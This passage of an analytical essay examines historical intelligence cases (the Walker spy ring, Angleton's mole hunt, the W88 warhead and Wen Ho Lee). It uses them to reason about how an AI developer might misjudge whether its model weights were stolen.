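Acting on the suspicion might not have helped either. New cipher systems for a worldwide fleet would have been very expensive, and Walker and Whitworth would have passed the new material to Moscow. The navy needed to find the spies, but it never did. FBI Studies (2015) recounts that Walker's estranged wife, Barbara, telephoned the FBI in Boston in November 1984 and reported him. The FBI arrested him the following May.

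The navy's first estimate of the damage was too low. According to The Washington Post's *Navy Says Fleet Code Breached* (1985), its most senior officer, Admiral James Watkins, called the loss "very serious" but not "catastrophic" in June 1985. In July a KGB defector, Vitaly Yurchenko, told the FBI that Walker's material had let the Soviets decipher over a million messages. According to USNI News' *John Walker Spy Ring U.S. Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014), Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, concluded that the Soviet Union had made significant gains in naval warfare by learning about American weapons, sensors and tactics. Smith suspects that many of the messages were months old by the time anyone in Moscow read them, and that the worst harm therefore came from what they taught the Soviet navy about its own weaknesses and the next generation of American weapons. The two countries never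 went to war, so neither learned how much the keys would have mattered in battle.

Once the navy knew about Walker, people could also blame him for too much. In 1970 American forces raided a prison camp at Son Tay in North Vietnam and found it empty. Smith wonders whether the Soviets had read about the raid and warned the North Vietnamese, but he admits that the Soviets might not have risked such a valuable source to do so, and that the North Vietnamese may have had their own information. After a theft is confirmed, people can use it to explain every earlier setback, and most of these explanations are as hard to check as the ones they replace.

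### Angleton's search for a mole

James Angleton ran the CIA's counterintelligence staff, which protected the agency from foreign spies, from 1954 to 1974. He became convinced that a Soviet mole was working inside the CIA. His suspicion had some basis, since the Soviets had already recruited Kim Philby, a senior British intelligence officer. Angleton found support in Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer who defected in 1961 and described a grand Soviet plan to deceive the West. Golitsyn's analysis "meshed completely" with Angleton's theories, according to *The Monster Plot* (2011), an article in the CIA's in-house journal.

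Another KGB defector, Yuri Nosenko, said that the Soviets had no mole in the CIA. Golitsyn called him a false defector, and Angleton agreed (Time's *Stalking The Red Intruders*). The CIA imprisoned Nosenko and subjected him to hostile interrogation. *Cunning Passages Contrived Corridors*, a CIA paper on how writers have portrayed Angleton, includes the common claim that he ordered this among the stories that are frequently contradictory or impossible to verify.

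An internal CIA study calls the method behind these judgements "mirror reading". Officers who practised it distrusted information from any source they thought tainted, even when they could have checked it. A defector who denied that there was a mole could therefore seem to have been sent to protect one.

That reasoning is flawed. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 50% chance of a mole, and that the next defector is equally likely to warn of one or to deny it. If a denial would raise the officer's estimate to 60%, a warning must lower it to 40%, because the two possible estimates must average to the original 50%. If he counts both as evidence of a mole, nothing a defector says can weaken his belief. Angleton could have avoided this error only if he had independent grounds for trusting Golitsyn over Nosenko, but his main reason for trusting Golitsyn seems to have been that Golitsyn agreed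 with him.

Time reports that about 40 officers in the CIA's Soviet division came under suspicion and that Angleton's staff seriously investigated 14 of them, on no better grounds than a Russian background or a surname beginning with K. Three senior officials later sued the agency and won six-figure compensation. CF2R's *In his defector he trusted* says that nearly 100 careers were ruined, which is hard to reconcile with Time's figures, and that about 20 Soviet defectors could not prove they were genuine.

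The damage to the CIA's work is less certain. The internal study says that mirror reading delayed the recruitment of new sources and cast doubt on existing ones, but it does not examine in depth how much intelligence was lost as a result. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1992) goes further, saying that operations against the Soviet Union virtually stopped, but *Cunning Passages* lists a similar claim among the doubtful stories. The damage to careers is better documented because the people harmed knew about it and could go to court, whereas a Soviet official turned away as a potential source leaves little trace.

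In the search for a mole, suspicion eventually fell on the head of the Soviet division, on Angleton himself and even on William Colby, the CIA's director. Colby dismissed Angleton in 1974. Four years later Cleveland Cram, a retired officer, began an official inquiry into Angleton's career, including whether his operations had served the agency at all (The Intercept's *The Complex Legacy of CIA Counterintelligence Chief James Angleton* (2018)). The CIA changed course because Colby decided that the search was doing too much harm, although nobody had proved that there was no mole.

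### The W88 and Wen Ho Lee

In the case of the W88, the warhead on the submarine-launched Trident II missile, American officials were largely right that a rival had taken their secrets but wrong about who had supplied them. In the 1990s, monitoring of Chinese nuclear tests suggested that China was developing smaller and lighter warheads, and American officials doubted that it could have done so alone. Then a Chinese man whom the CIA had not recruited gave it a pile of documents, including one with design information on the W88 (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The China Problem*). The CIA later came to believe that Chinese intelligence had sent him. The information could still be accurate, but it was now much harder to say why the Americans had received it.

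In April 1999 the US intelligence agencies published the conclusions of a joint damage assessment. They found that China had obtained classified nuclear weapons information by espionage, covering several warheads including the W88, and that the information had "probably accelerated" its work on future weapons (Congressional Research Service's *China*). A panel of outside experts reviewed the assessment and added that China still had major gaps in its weapons programme (Arms Control Association's *Introductory Note From the Damage Assessment Review Panel*).

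A senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times (1999) that the experts couldn't determine how much China had taken or how important it was. They didn't know whether China had acquired blueprints or had picked up details from American scientists who talked too freely at conferences. China had also learned from the press, declassified American reports and its own research. The experts' findings were more cautious than the public argument about them, and the Carnegie Endowment (1999) complained that they had been lost in a "political firestorm".

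Investigators didn't know how much information about the W88 nuclear warhead had been stolen, or how, so the theft was poor evidence against any particular person. They nevertheless concentrated on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. Lee had broken security rules by moving nuclear files from a classified computer system to an unclassified one, but this didn't show that he had given the W88 design to China. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, but in December 1999 they charged him with 59 counts of mishandling information. He spent about nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before pleading guilty to one count. The judge apologised to him for how the government had held him. A Justice Department review led by a prosecutor, Randy Bellows, found that the Energy Department's inquiry had focused on Lee too early and that the FBI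 had relied on that inquiry without checking its premises.

The investigators had treated three questions as one: whether China had the information, whether it came from Los Alamos, and whether Lee had passed it on. They had good evidence for the first, and this seems to have made them more confident about the other two than they should have been. A developer that finds its weights on a rival's servers could likewise be too quick to conclude that the first engineer with odd access logs leaked them.

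The W88 is also the closest of these cases to a stolen model, because China obtained part of a design and not just messages. But Jay Davis, who headed a Pentagon agency for reducing weapons threats, said that even with the blueprints, China would need years of experiments and engineering to build the warhead (Cole (1999), in *Strategic Weapons*). Critics called this a whitewash, but it is true that a warhead design doesn't include the tools and skills for making the warhead. The comparison is therefore limited, because stolen weights are ready to run.

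### How the mistakes ended

| Case | Main loss | Who bore it | Time until correction | What could be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigma | Orders and positions read for most of the war | German forces, especially U-boat crews | About 33 years, from 1941 to 1974 | Nothing, because the war was long over |
| Walker | Over a million messages, and knowledge of weapons and tactics | The US Navy | About 17 years | The navy could change its keys, but the Soviets kept what they had learned |
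| Angleton | Careers, and an unknown number of sources | CIA officers, defectors and the agency | About 13 years after Golitsyn defected | Three officials won compensation |
| W88 | Lee's job and about nine months of his freedom | Lee | About 18 months after his dismissal | His release, but not the lost time |

(The last row covers only the case against Lee. Nobody could take back what China had learned about the warhead.)

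The original investigators did not discover their own mistake in any of the four cases. The two navies learned the truth from a former enemy and from a spy's wife. The two hunts for traitors ended when a higher authority, a director or a court, stopped them. People who are falsely accused know something is wrong and have every reason to say so, but sailors don't know that the enemy is reading their messages, and a developer's staff wouldn't know that their model had been secretly copied. Nor would complaints from victims be a safeguard against a needless race caused by a false belief in theft. The main victims would be members of the public using a poorly tested model, who would have no idea why nobody had tested it properly.

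These cases can't show how common either mistake is. They are famous because they went badly, and the longer ones had more time to do damage that historians write about. If a navy suspects its cipher, replaces it in time and never learns whether it was right, there is no scandal to investigate. An agency that has no mole and doesn't overreact to the possibility of one leaves even less of a record. We also don't know about thefts that are still secret, as the Allies' codebreaking was for almost 30 years after the war.

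Reading a rival's messages also differs from having a copy of its model. The Allies learned where U-boats were going, but a thief with only the weights does not learn how long the developer plans to pause. More importantly, the German navy could have ended its losses. Meyer thinks that any one of several improvements already under development, properly used, could have shut the codebreakers out. A better decision would therefore have avoided nearly everything the navy lost after those improvements became available. A developer whose weights have been stolen has no such remedy, so it would still suffer much of the loss even if it guessed correctly on the first day.
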